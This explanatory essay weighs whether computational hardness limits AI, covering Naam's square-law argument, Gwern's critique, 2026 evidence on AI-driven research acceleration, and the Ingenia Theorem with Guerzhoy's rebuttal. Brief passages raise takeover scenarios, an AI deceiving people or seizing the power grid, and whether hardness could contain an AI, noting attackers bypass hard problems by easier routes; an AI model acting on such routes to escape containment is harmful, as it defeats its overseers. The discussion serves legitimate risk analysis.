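A writer on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reached a similar view by analogy with chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns. The writer, who had studied complexity theory, found it "very plausible" that machine design would follow the same pattern. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good had claimed that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. No explosion would occur if returns diminished fast enough,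 so the blog writer put the burden of proof on those who predict one.

Myhrvold's argument in *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*, published in Scientific American, starts from the fact that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers. He wrote that each faster machine or cleverer algorithm has opened up a new class of problems, "but only with human help". He concluded that people who work at the boundary of what computers can solve would have plenty to do, at least for now.

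Adams's version is the most general. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay for the investment firm Pebblebed, he observes that nobody has a mathematical definition of intelligence from which to prove what a superintelligence could do. Computational hardness does have one, and the theorems about it cover every possible program, however clever its author. Adams complains that arguments about superintelligence usually start by granting the machine godlike computing power, then ask whether it could deceive people or seize the power grid. In his view, an AI would run into intractable problems everywhere, just as people do. Engineers could also add more of these obstacles, as cryptographers do when they design codes that attackers can break only by solving a hard problem.

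How much a hard problem limits a more powerful solver depends on how fast the work grows with the problem's size. Suppose a computer becomes a million times faster. If the work grows with the square of the size, the computer can handle problems a thousand times larger in the same time, and if it grows with the cube, a hundred times larger. But if the work doubles whenever the size increases by one, the speed-up adds only about 20 to the size, for example from 100 to 120, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

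So the argument is strong for problems with exponential growth, provided that an exact answer is required and no shortcut exists. It is much weaker for Naam's main example, the square law. A problem that takes *N*² steps is in P, so NP-hardness gives no reason to think it is intractable.

### What the square law implies

Naam wrote "if designing intelligence is an N^2 problem", so the square law was only a supposition, and the 70% figure he derived from it was a mistake. In a Reddit thread about the figure, ChickenOfDoom, Drachefly and others asked why an AI cleverer than its makers should do worse than they had. One of them pointed to Naam's reply in the comments on his original post and explained that he had divided by the square root of 2 when he should have multiplied. In the updated version on his own site, Naam says that the successor would be 40% more intelligent than its designer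 and the next would be 19% more intelligent again, with the improvements "topping out at an overall doubling".

One of Naam's readers, Paul Baumbart, had plotted this kind of growth for several levels of difficulty. In his model, "intelligence" means the ability to do AI research, and a designer of ability 1 can build an AI of ability 2. Let *p* be the exponent of difficulty, so that building an AI of ability *b* takes work proportional to *b* to the power *p*. If each designer works in proportion to its own ability *a*, with the same time and the same computing power as the one before, then

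*bᵖ* = 2*ᵖ* × *a*, and so *b* = 2 × *a*^(1/*p*).

Under the square law, *p* is 2 and each successor has twice the square root of its designer's ability. The human team has ability 1 and builds an AI of ability 2, which builds one of ability 2√2, or about 2.83. This is 141% of its designer's ability, which matches Naam's correction. The next two have abilities of 3.36 and 3.67, and the sequence approaches 4. For any exponent above 1, the limit is 2^(*p*/(*p* − 1)), the level at which a designer can only reproduce its own ability. The table gives results for five exponents. Except for the figures that match Naam's correction, these were calculated for this report from Baumbart's assumptions.

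| Exponent *p* | First AI | Second | Third | Fourth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | none |
| 1.1 | 2 | 3.76 | 6.66 | 11.2 | 2,048 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3.17 | 4.32 | 5.31 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.79 | 2.83 |

Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. This is true in this model in the sense that growth eventually levels off for every exponent above 1. But with an exponent of 1.1, the tenth AI would be about 108 times as able as the original human team, and the ceiling of 2,048 times that team's ability would matter little to people living through those ten generations.

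The ceiling also depends on holding resources fixed. If computing power instead doubles with each generation after the first, and the work a designer can do is proportional to its ability times its computing power, the square law gives 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with no limit. Naam acknowledged that Baumbart's graph left out the benefit of hardware that improves for other reasons.

More time also lets an AI build a more capable successor. An AI of ability 2 can't build one of ability 4 in a single period, but it can in two. The AI of ability 4 then needs four periods to build one of ability 8, which needs eight periods to build one of ability 16. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so under the square law Naam is right to reject a hard takeoff. But he is wrong that intelligence would stop increasing after one doubling, unless every designer has to stop work after the same length of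 time.

The mistaken 70% figure is correct for a different starting point. If the team could build only an AI half as able as itself, then under the square law that AI, working alone, would produce a successor 70% as able as the AI. Naam did expect the first smarter-than-human AI to be far less able than the combined people and computers behind it. But nobody would have to use the worse successor, since the AI could copy itself and the human team could keep working.

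No theorem gives the exponent, because no one has defined "design a mind of intelligence 2" as a mathematical problem. Adams's complaint about the word "intelligence" therefore damages Naam's argument as much as it damages the predictions of superintelligence that Adams had in mind. The chemistry example shows that the difficulty of some valuable problems grows faster than their size, which is a reason to take exponents above 1 seriously. But it can't show whether the exponent for AI research is 1.1 or 3, and the limits for those two values differ by a factor of more than 700.

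### Gwern's eight steps

Even a correct exponent would leave a gap between solving slightly larger problems and having little effect on the world. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen reconstructed the argument that would fill the gap:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to hard complexity classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. An agent can solve problems in those classes only when they are small.
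3. The best agent can therefore solve problems only slightly larger than other agents can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore make little long-run difference.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.
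8. So the arrival of intelligent AI agents would make little difference overall.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the steps, but considers each of the first five questionable or false. He objects to step 1 because the hardness proofs usually concern exact answers in the worst case, whereas people have found near-perfect tours of almost two million cities. Agents can also change the task. For example, a warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way, so engineers put lines or barcodes on the floor.

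Gwern objects to step 3 because complexity classes ignore constant factors, which are differences in speed that stay the same whatever the size of the problem. Careful programming and specialised chips can make a program run several orders of magnitude faster without changing its complexity class. A capable agent can also acquire more hardware, as Google and Amazon have done with their millions of processor cores. How much this helps depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. A thousand times more computing would help greatly with a problem that takes *N*² steps, but if the work doubles with each unit of size, the largest problem that can be solved would grow by only about 10 units. Step 3 therefore still holds for exact solutions to problems of the second kind.

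Step 4 moves from mathematics to consequences. Gwern objects that in competition, a small advantage can decide who gets the whole reward, and this objection doesn't depend on the growth rate. He compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent would likewise gain a serious advantage over its rivals by removing the last 1–2% of waste from its routes.

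These examples are good evidence about contests, but some rewards don't depend on beating anyone. For example, a slightly better weather forecast is worth only slightly more to a farmer. Step 4 is therefore true of some tasks but not all, and whether it holds for AI depends on how much of an AI's work is competitive.

Small advantages also accumulate over time, contrary to step 5. Gwern cites an estimate by Choi and colleagues (2021) that professional Go players lose about 1.2 percentage points of their chance of victory with each move. An opponent who avoids most of these small losses will nearly always win. Step 7 also leaves out the number of copies that could run. A program that was as good as a person, but no better at any hard problem, could still transform an economy if a billion copies were running.

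William Hertling, who also writes science fiction, had made this last point in a 2014 reply to Naam. He agreed that a hard takeoff was unlikely, partly because testing takes time. If an AI had 1,000 ideas for improving itself and each took 12 hours to train and test, testing them one at a time would take 1.4 years, and an AI that already occupied 10,000 computers couldn't easily test many at once. But if hardware kept improving at the pace of Moore's law, the same AI would need only 100 computers ten years later and one computer ten years after that. There could then be enormous numbers of copies of the AI, even if it had not become any more intelligent.

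Gwern also compares cats and humans to argue that diminishing returns can still have large effects. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a human about 86 billion, or 113 times as many. Even if each added neuron contributed less than the one before, humans still remade the planet. Neuron counts are a crude measure of intelligence (elephants have about three times as many as we do), so the comparison doesn't measure the returns to intelligence. But it is a useful counterexample to the assumption that diminishing returns must have small effects.

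### A limit that binds humans too

Complexity results apply to problems rather than to particular kinds of solver, so they are a poor guide to how humans and machines compare. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist whom Gwern quotes, wrote that P ≠ NP would restrict all classical digital computation and might plausibly restrict human brains as well, but would not rule out robots taking over the world. To defeat humanity, the robots would only need imperfect rules of thumb that were better than the ones evolution has given us, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

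Aaronson himself noted that his point also applies in the other direction, since a proof that P = NP might speed up a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one. Knowing that humans and machines share a limit on what is feasible doesn't tell us how far below it either is. Nothing in the theory suggests that human abilities lie just under that limit, and chess programs have shown that they don't in at least one computationally hard game.

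Adams could accept this and still say that hard problems will contain an AI. Cryptography is a strong example, because designers choose the problem and can make it as large as they like. An AI far more intelligent than any human might be unable to read a well-encrypted message without the key. But attackers seldom need to solve the hard problem. Gwern lists methods of the US National Security Agency that Edward Snowden's leaks revealed, including intercepting computers in the post to install bugs, tapping private cables between data centres, and obtaining keys by legal order or by hacking. The agency could read messages even when the encryption was sound, because it had found an easier task that gave the same result.

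Anyone who argues that complexity would contain AI in general must show that every route to a harmful outcome requires solving a computationally hard problem, and many people have done terrible harm without solving one. Adams concedes that he has no exact translation from cryptography to AI safety. He mainly demands that anyone who proposes extreme measures, such as banning whole branches of computing research, offer an argument as rigorous as complexity theory. That may be a reasonable burden of proof, but it gives no estimate of what an AI could do.

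### Myhrvold's claim and the mathematics of 2026

Myhrvold's article can be tested more directly, because he made a claim about who would do the hard mathematics. In September 2026, Naam wrote in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that OpenAI had recently reported an AI-generated proof resolving the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. The problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, is whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the proof took 88 hours.

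If the proof is correct, it doesn't contradict any theorem that Myhrvold relied on. Undecidable problems remain undecidable, and deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is still NP-complete in the usual formal systems. But the Navier–Stokes question is one instance, and complexity theory makes no prediction about single instances. The result undermines the inference that hard problems will leave work for people. That inference also requires humans to remain better than computers at whatever is hard, which, as Aaronson's remark implies, doesn't follow from hardness alone. Myhrvold's own examples of machine skill, chess and Go, were already a problem for his argument, since both are computationally hard when generalised to larger boards.

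The better part of Myhrvold's case was historical. NASA once employed people to do arithmetic by hand, and after machines took over, it employed even more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists. In Hesse's terms, the vertical relation is that faster arithmetic created a demand for methods that only people could devise. That relation would no longer hold if a machine devised the methods itself. The 2026 result shows that the share of the work machines can do "only with human help" is now smaller than Myhrvold expected. It doesn't show that mathematicians have run out of work, since people may still choose the questions, build the systems and judge which results matter.

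Mathematics was probably a favourable case for AI. As Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains, checking a mathematical answer is easier than finding it, so an AI can produce many problems and answers, keep the ones that pass the check and train on those. Naam accepts that AI already has "narrow superintelligence" in games and is acquiring it in the most formal parts of mathematics. He doesn't expect progress to be as fast where checking is slow or people disagree about what counts as a good answer.

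### Measuring the returns to AI research

The square law was a guess about a quantity that researchers can, in principle, measure. They can study how much AI systems speed up AI research and how much harder each further improvement is to find. Progress would accelerate by itself only if the first effect were stronger than the second.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that philosophers who defended an intelligence explosion assumed rapid growth without enough support. A forum *Summary* of the paper mentions a finding by Thompson and colleagues (2022) that exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in performance. This resembles Naam's chemistry example, but whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a player who gains 400 rating points has ten times better odds against the same opponent, so a linear gain in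 rating is an exponential gain in odds. AI researchers estimated in interviews that automating their work would speed up progress by a factor of 2 to 20, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

Naam's article of September 2026 replaced the analogy with data from AI companies. He estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He relied heavily on OpenAI's records of how often its models completed internal research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, and July's result was no better than the average.

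Benchmarks had suggested that AI could do much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that a model called Mythos Preview could do 80% of coding tasks that take a person three hours. Naam extrapolated from a general index of AI capability to estimate about four hours for one recent OpenAI model and 11 hours for another. Four hours is 16 times as long as 15 minutes, but he warned that this comparison is between different tasks.

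The 15-minute figure measures how much research AI can do alone, and a low figure today is compatible with any exponent. The lack of improvement between January and July is more relevant, but researchers may give harder tasks to better models, so the figure could stay flat even as models improve. Naam himself noted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be the next to do so.

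More direct evidence on diminishing returns comes from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. According to Noahpinion, they found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last. They estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that new ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find, and that companies had kept up the pace by spending more. Similarly, under the square law, if computing power doubles with every generation, ability grows without limit, but only as long as somebody pays for the next doubling.

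METR's later report on the AI company Anthropic points the other way. It found that progress there had accelerated in late 2025, and not because of faster growth in training compute. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI itself. The report used Anthropic's internal measure of capability and data that outsiders can't inspect, which may partly explain why Naam, who used public measures, had seen no acceleration. The report persuaded some forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought they should have changed their forecasts months earlier, given what the companies had already disclosed.

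METR's finding is evidence that the loop exists and is fairly strong, but not yet that it is a runaway, because adding a large amount of AI labour should speed up research even under the square law. Telling the exponents apart would require checking whether the next doubling of capability takes less time than the last when spending grows no faster than before.

Patel expects that it will. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI suddenly became good, because researchers can check many of the results and progress often comes from persistence and from connecting known ideas. He adds that an automated researcher working day and night at 10 times human speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. His comparison with mathematics is also an analogy, but it is more specific than Naam's because he identifies the property that is supposed to produce the effect.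 Its weak point is that a computer can check a proof quickly, while researchers may need a long and expensive experiment to learn the value of a new training method.

The length of such experiments matters even if returns don't diminish. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord showed that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that much depends on the "generation time", the time taken to go once around the loop. For example, in Baumbart's model with an exponent of one half, improvements get easier to find, and the successive abilities would be 2, 8, 128 and 32,768. That is far faster than exponential growth, but if every generation takes a year, ability is still finite after any number of years. A hard takeoff also needs the generations to get shorter, and the time needed for training runs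 and experiments may not shrink as fast as the time needed for thinking.

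## The view that building human-level AI is itself an intractable problem

Naam assumed that people would eventually build an AI as capable as themselves, and doubted only that it would then improve itself quickly. Other writers think computational hardness could stop engineers before they reach that point, because the search for a human-level AI among all possible programs may be impossible to finish. In 2024 a group of cognitive scientists claimed to have proved something like this.

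### Problems called "AI-complete"

In the 1980s, AI researchers began to call a problem "AI-complete" if a program apparently couldn't solve it without general human-level intelligence. The usual examples were understanding language and images. To translate a novel well, a program may have to know how people behave at funerals and what happens to a glass that falls off a table. A program that knew all this could presumably do many other things.

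The term "AI-complete" imitates "NP-complete". For it to apply in the same sense, a problem would have to belong to a defined class of AI problems, and every other problem in the class would have to reduce to it. It is hard to say what would count as a reduction between the everyday versions of these problems. For example, photographing a page that reads "Translate this sentence into French" turns a translation task into an image, but this reduces translation to vision only if "understanding an image" includes carrying out the instructions in it.

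Dafna Shahaf and Eyal Amir tried to supply a theory in *Towards a Theory of AI Completeness* (2007). They imagined a computer that can ask a person questions, and counted the work of each separately. To sort *n* photographs by attractiveness, for example, the computer could do the bookkeeping and ask the person to compare roughly *n* log *n* pairs. This measures how much human help a task needs, but not how hard it would be to replace the human with a program, because the person in the model simply gives answers.

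The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later proposed a definition closer to the original label. In his definition, an AI problem is one that an idealised human can solve, and it is AI-complete if every other AI problem can be converted into it in polynomial time. He argued that the Turing test, in which a program has to pass for a human in a written conversation, is AI-complete because the judge can raise any other AI problem during the conversation. This reduction works for any problem that fits into a conversation, but only because the test already contains all those problems. It also doesn't show that any of them are hard, since Yampolskiy's AI problems are by definition ones that people can solve.

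If reductions connected the problems that people called AI-complete, a good method for one would have solved the others almost at once. In 2012, however, a neural network made a large advance in classifying photographs, but nobody could use it to translate a novel. Language models later became good at translating, summarising and answering questions at about the same time, so the people who had grouped these tasks together were partly right. These abilities improved together because the tasks shared a training method and much of their data, not because anyone had found a way to turn one task into another. "AI-complete" was an informal prediction about which abilities would arrive together, without the kind of proof that establishes NP-completeness.

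### Kosoy's conjecture

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more mathematical link to NP-completeness in the forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design*. She argued that there was "a significant probability" that designing a general AI from scratch is intractable. In the comments, she called her reasoning "handwaving".

Kosoy argued partly by analogy. A fast method for one NP-complete problem could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly, and she suspected that mathematics rules out such "magic wands". She argued that a general AI would be a magic wand too, because people could give it any problem. A commenter replied that humans aren't magic wands, so a human-level AI needn't be one either. Kosoy accepted that human brains presumably contain no fast method for NP-complete problems, but claimed that the difficulty of producing an agent grows very fast with the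 agent's intelligence.

She also appealed to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data seen so far. No computer can carry it out in full. Limiting each program to *T* steps makes the method computable, but the time it takes grows roughly as *T* × 2^*T*. Under certain assumptions, a fast solver for NP-complete problems would make this limited version tractable. Kosoy thought that people's talent for finding patterns was close to Solomonoff induction. Several commenters doubted this, and one pointed out that machine learning produces very accurate models of data without doing anything like Solomonoff induction.

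The conjecture itself starts from a measure that scores every program by its intelligence. Designing an AI is then an optimisation problem, which is to find a program with as high a score as possible, and Kosoy conjectured that the difficulty of this problem is exponential in the program's length. She guessed that intelligent programs have high Levin–Kolmogorov complexity. For a string *x*, this is the smallest value of

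*L*(*p*) + log *T*(*p*)

over all programs *p* that produce *x*, where *L* is the program's length and *T* is its running time. If we measure length in bits and take logarithms to base 2, a string of complexity *k* takes any program of length *L* at least 2^(*k* − *L*) steps to produce. For example, if an AI's code has a complexity of 1,000 bits, a 900-bit program that designs it must run for at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

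One commenter observed that high complexity doesn't by itself make something hard to find. Random strings have the highest complexity, yet anyone can produce one by tossing a coin. Similarly, an engineer doesn't need one particular program, only one that is intelligent enough. So the conjecture requires intelligent programs to be rare as well as complex.

The formula also shows that a designer could avoid the search by starting with enough information about the answer. A design program containing that information can be about as long as *k*, and then the bound on its running time almost disappears. Kosoy said that some of the rules of thumb in human brains couldn't practically be invented "without copying the answer from the actual brain", and she expected people to copy it by reverse-engineering the brain. She wrote this before large language models existed, and training a model on the writing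 of millions of people may be another way to copy part of the answer, without knowing how a brain works.

Evolution is an obvious difficulty for the conjecture, since it produced human intelligence with limited resources. Kosoy attributed this to luck, arguing that even an extremely improbable event happens somewhere in an infinite universe, and that observers exist only on the planets where it happened. She supposed that human intelligence combines an "easy" module, which natural selection could improve step by step, with a "hard" one that appeared by chance, probably in a chimp-like ancestor. She later added a note that her treatment of this kind of reasoning was "unforgivably oversimplified".

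One commenter thought the record of AI suggested instead that the steps leading up to the chimp were the harder ones. Computers had already outdone people at chess and logistics, which chimps can't do at all, but still struggled to recognise objects in a jungle or coordinate with rivals, which chimps and wolves do well. Kosoy replied that she wasn't sure where the hard step lay, and that AI still failed at creative work such as proving theorems. The mathematical results of 2026 make that reply much weaker. They don't refute the conjecture, because the systems that produced them had learned from human work, but they make it important to know whether engineers can build human-level AI by training it on examples of what humans do.

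### The Ingenia Theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that nobody could find a human-level AI by machine learning in a realistic amount of time, and they offer a proof. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so such an AI is possible in principle. They call their result the Ingenia Theorem after Dr Ingenia, a fictional engineer who works under ideal conditions, with error-free data and any learning method she likes, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

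Dr Ingenia's task is a problem called AI-by-Learning. She can draw as many samples as she has time for from a distribution 𝒟, where each sample pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a human might show in it. Situations are strings of *n* bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the smaller set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation *s*. From the samples she has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit *K*, such that

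Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random. The extra term ε(*n*) only has to be non-negligible, which means that for large *n* it is at least 1/*n^d* for some fixed *d*. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, 16 of them human-like in each situation, and take *n* = 100 and ε(*n*) = 1/*n*². A random choice is human-like about 1.56% of the time, and the behaviour of Dr Ingenia's program would have to be human-like about 1.57% of the time. She doesn't have to produce such a program on every attempt, as long as her probability of success is also non-negligible.

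The proof uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection to human thought. The input is a length limit *k* and a source of random samples, each consisting of an *n*-bit string and a label that is 0 or 1. The solver knows in advance that one of two cases holds:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of length at most *k* always predicts the label correctly.
- **Chance:** no program of length at most *k*, however slow, is right with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

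The margin in the second case shrinks very quickly. If *c* is one half and the strings are 10,000 bits long, the margin is 1/2¹⁰⁰. Even cases this different can be hard to tell apart, just as a well-encrypted message looks like random noise to anyone without the key. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that distinguishing the two cases is intractable, given standard assumptions in complexity theory.

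The reduction then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*.
3. Run M on samples from this instance to get a program *A*.
4. Test *A* on fresh samples and count how often it predicts the label.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and keep the program with the best score.
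6. Answer "perfect" if that program does non-negligibly better than 50%, and "chance" otherwise.

In the perfect case a good program exists, so each run of M has some probability of finding a program that beats guessing. If that probability is 1%, the probability that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%. In the chance case no short program beats guessing by more than a negligible margin, so M can't return one, and testing on enough fresh samples makes a misleading lucky score unlikely. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method, AI-by-Learning has none either. The reduction goes in the right direction, from the problem known to be hard to AI-by-Learning.

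Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers face a harder task than Dr Ingenia, with messier data and a higher standard to meet, so the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. They conclude that any AI produced in the next few decades would be a "decoy" that differs from humans in exponentially many situations, and that people who find it human-like haven't tested it critically enough. They also argue that engineers couldn't get around the theorem by learning vision, language and reasoning separately, because if they could learn and combine the parts tractably, they would have a tractable way to learn the whole.

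### Two meanings of one letter

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy traced the error to the use of the symbol 𝒟. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published his rebuttal in 2026.

Van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning with 𝒟 as the distribution of human behaviour. In step 2 of the reduction, however, 𝒟 can be any distribution that an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, provided a computer can draw samples from it in polynomial time. A method that learns human behaviour might work only because that behaviour has a particular structure. Given samples from another distribution, it could return a useless program even in the perfect case, and the procedure would wrongly output "chance".

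If M has to work for every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, the proof works, and Guerzhoy notes that the paper's appendix does require M to learn "regardless of the distribution". AI-by-Learning is then the general problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples, which theorists have known to be intractable since the 1980s, and the result isn't specifically about people. If M has to work only for human behaviour, the name "AI-by-Learning" fits, but nobody has reduced Perfect-vs-Chance to that problem.

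Guerzhoy uses substitution to show the flaw in the proof, a check that also works on other arguments of this kind. Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" throughout with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a large image collection that researchers use to train and test classifiers. The mathematics stays the same, because no step uses any fact about humans. The argument would therefore prove that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. A defender could say that the network succeeded against astronomical odds. Guerzhoy answers with an easier task, learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The argument would imply that this is intractable too, although a beginner could write the program.

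Human behaviour is one instance of the general learning problem, and a worst-case theorem about the problem doesn't show how hard that instance is. Guerzhoy says that inferring its difficulty from the theorem is like calling a particular logical formula intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete, when it might be one of the easy formulas with two alternatives in each clause.

This also undermines the claim to have found a lower bound. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr Ingenia's task easier in several ways, such as by giving her clean data and setting a low standard of success. But they also made it harder by requiring her method to work for every distribution, and they didn't show that this general task is no harder than the human one.

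The low standard makes the task trivial for some human behaviour. Suppose a program must choose the next word in an English text from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 500 of which would sound natural at each point. A random guess is then human-like 1% of the time. About one word in twenty of ordinary English text is "the", so a program that always answers "the" beats random guessing by a wide margin, however long the preceding text is. The theorem is still true, because other distributions have no such regularities. But van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's standard, which a program that always answers "the" meets in this example.

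### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy argues that a repaired version of van Rooij and colleagues' intractability proof would face serious barriers. He doesn't claim that human-level AI is feasible, and he agrees with them that nobody has proved it inevitable.

The most basic challenge in proving that building human-level AI is intractable is to define "human-like" behaviour mathematically. A reduction has to produce instances of the target problem, so whoever constructs it must know exactly what those instances are. For AI-by-Learning, this means describing the distribution of human behaviour, which is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves reflects the rules of chess, for example, and photographs of natural scenes have regularities that random dots lack. Requiring only that the distribution can be sampled in polynomial time rules out very little by comparison, since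 it permits a distribution full of ungrammatical strings that no human would be likely to write.

One possible repair is to find a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can follow written procedures, including the steps of a cryptographic function whose outputs seem random to anyone who sees only its inputs and outputs. If people can carry out any algorithm, records of what they do might include examples as hard as any in Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because working memory is small. They would use pen and paper, and if the data included what they wrote at each step, learning might become much easier.

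Leaving out those steps could make the task hard for an uninteresting reason. Nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a one-time pad, a secret random key used only once, but this doesn't show that human thought is hard to learn. Guerzhoy adds that if people only run known algorithms or close variants, the training data might contain the code for them. Anyone who makes this repair has to show that the unlearnable part of the data matters in its own right.

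A proof would probably also have to deal with inductive bias, meaning a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that no method beats the others on a completely arbitrary problem, but a method can do much better on problems that suit it. Convolutional networks, the kind that succeeded on ImageNet, look for the same small patterns in every part of an image, which suits photographs because an edge or an ear can appear anywhere. No theorem rules out a bias that suits human thought equally well, though engineers may never find one.

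A more cautious version of the original claim partly allows for this. In its account of a talk by van Rooij, the Dutch online journal of language and literature Neerlandistiek (2024) reported that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That is closer to what the proof supports, but engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a network's design, so this version leaves open whether they could choose one that works.

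### The best defence of the theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues don't appear to have published a detailed reply to Guerzhoy, but their paper could support one. They could begin by denying that 𝒟 is arbitrary, since an efficient process has to be able to generate it and, in the perfect case, a short, efficient program has to predict it. If thinking is an efficient computation, human behaviour meets these conditions. Guerzhoy says that van Rooij herself has treated the restriction to efficient sampling as significant. On this view, anyone who expects machine learning to reach human level has to say which further property of human behaviour makes it learnable.

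The paper also gives a reason to think human behaviour lies near the hard end of the class, because human thought is general. A person can play chess, work out why an opponent has angrily left the room, and later put the scene in a novel. With pen and paper, people can in principle compute anything a computer can. ImageNet has a fixed set of labels, so success there might reveal little about a task with no such limits.

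This defence works best against someone who says that human-level AI is *bound* to arrive on the present path. Such a person needs a reason to think that the structure of human behaviour is learnable, and a few successes on narrower tasks don't prove that it is. But Van Rooij and colleagues go too far when they require a proof that a tractable procedure exists. In 2011 nobody could have given such a proof for classifying photographs, yet it would still have been reasonable to predict that image classifiers would soon improve.

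The defence doesn't rescue the claim that learning human behaviour *is* intractable. The brightness task belongs to the same class of distributions and is easy, so membership of the class doesn't show that a task is hard. The appeal to generality is better, but it is only an informal argument that a broad task is likely to contain hard parts. It also doesn't establish the paper's conclusion, because a program can fail at some very hard parts of a task and do well on the rest. People can't break good ciphers, for example, and nobody would expect a human-like AI to.

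The main concern of van Rooij and colleagues, that psychologists will mistake AI systems for explanations of the mind, doesn't depend on the theorem. In a Radboud University article about later work on this theme, Guest and van Rooij point out that people used tide tables to predict the tides long before anyone understood what caused them. The tables were accurate without explaining the tides, so the comparison supports the warning even if AI learns to predict human behaviour very well.

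### What kind of limit sceptics have in mind

The theorem is one of many arguments that language models can't reach human level. In a workshop paper, Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorted the best-known ones by the limit each would establish if it were correct. He distinguishes five kinds of claim about human-level language:

- **Computability:** no computer can produce it. Guerzhoy puts Ada Lovelace's remark of 1843 here, that Charles Babbage's proposed Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do.
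- **Complexity:** a computer could produce it, but not in a feasible time. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thought requires a solution to the frame problem, roughly that of working out which facts an action leaves unchanged, and this is intractable in general.
- **Learnability:** a feasible program exists, but language models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data. The Ingenia Theorem was meant to show this.
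- **Representation:** language models can't express the necessary program at all. The phrase "stochastic parrots" suggests this when it likens them to n-gram models, which choose each word by looking at the previous few and so can't add two numbers of any length.
- **Category error:** producing language as humans do isn't computation in the first place. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller came close to this view when they argued that training on the form of language alone can't teach its meaning.

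Guerzhoy found that surprisingly many of the arguments are claims about learnability, including some that seem stronger. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, has argued that human-level language requires an internal model of the world and that language models don't have one. But mathematicians have proved that large enough neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, so a network could probably represent a world model. The open question is whether it would learn one from text.

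The finding partly reflects Guerzhoy's decision to treat the criticism that language models lack some mechanism as, by default, a claim about learnability. He also admits that translating arguments into formal terms loses nuance, and several arguments fit more than one category. Still, his default is reasonable for modern networks, and the classification makes clear what evidence would count. A claim about representation needs a proof about what a network can express, while a claim about learnability depends on the data and the training method, so a better system can refute it. None of the arguments he could state formally is close to being proved, usually because cognitive science is too undeveloped or the available hardness results cover only the worst case.

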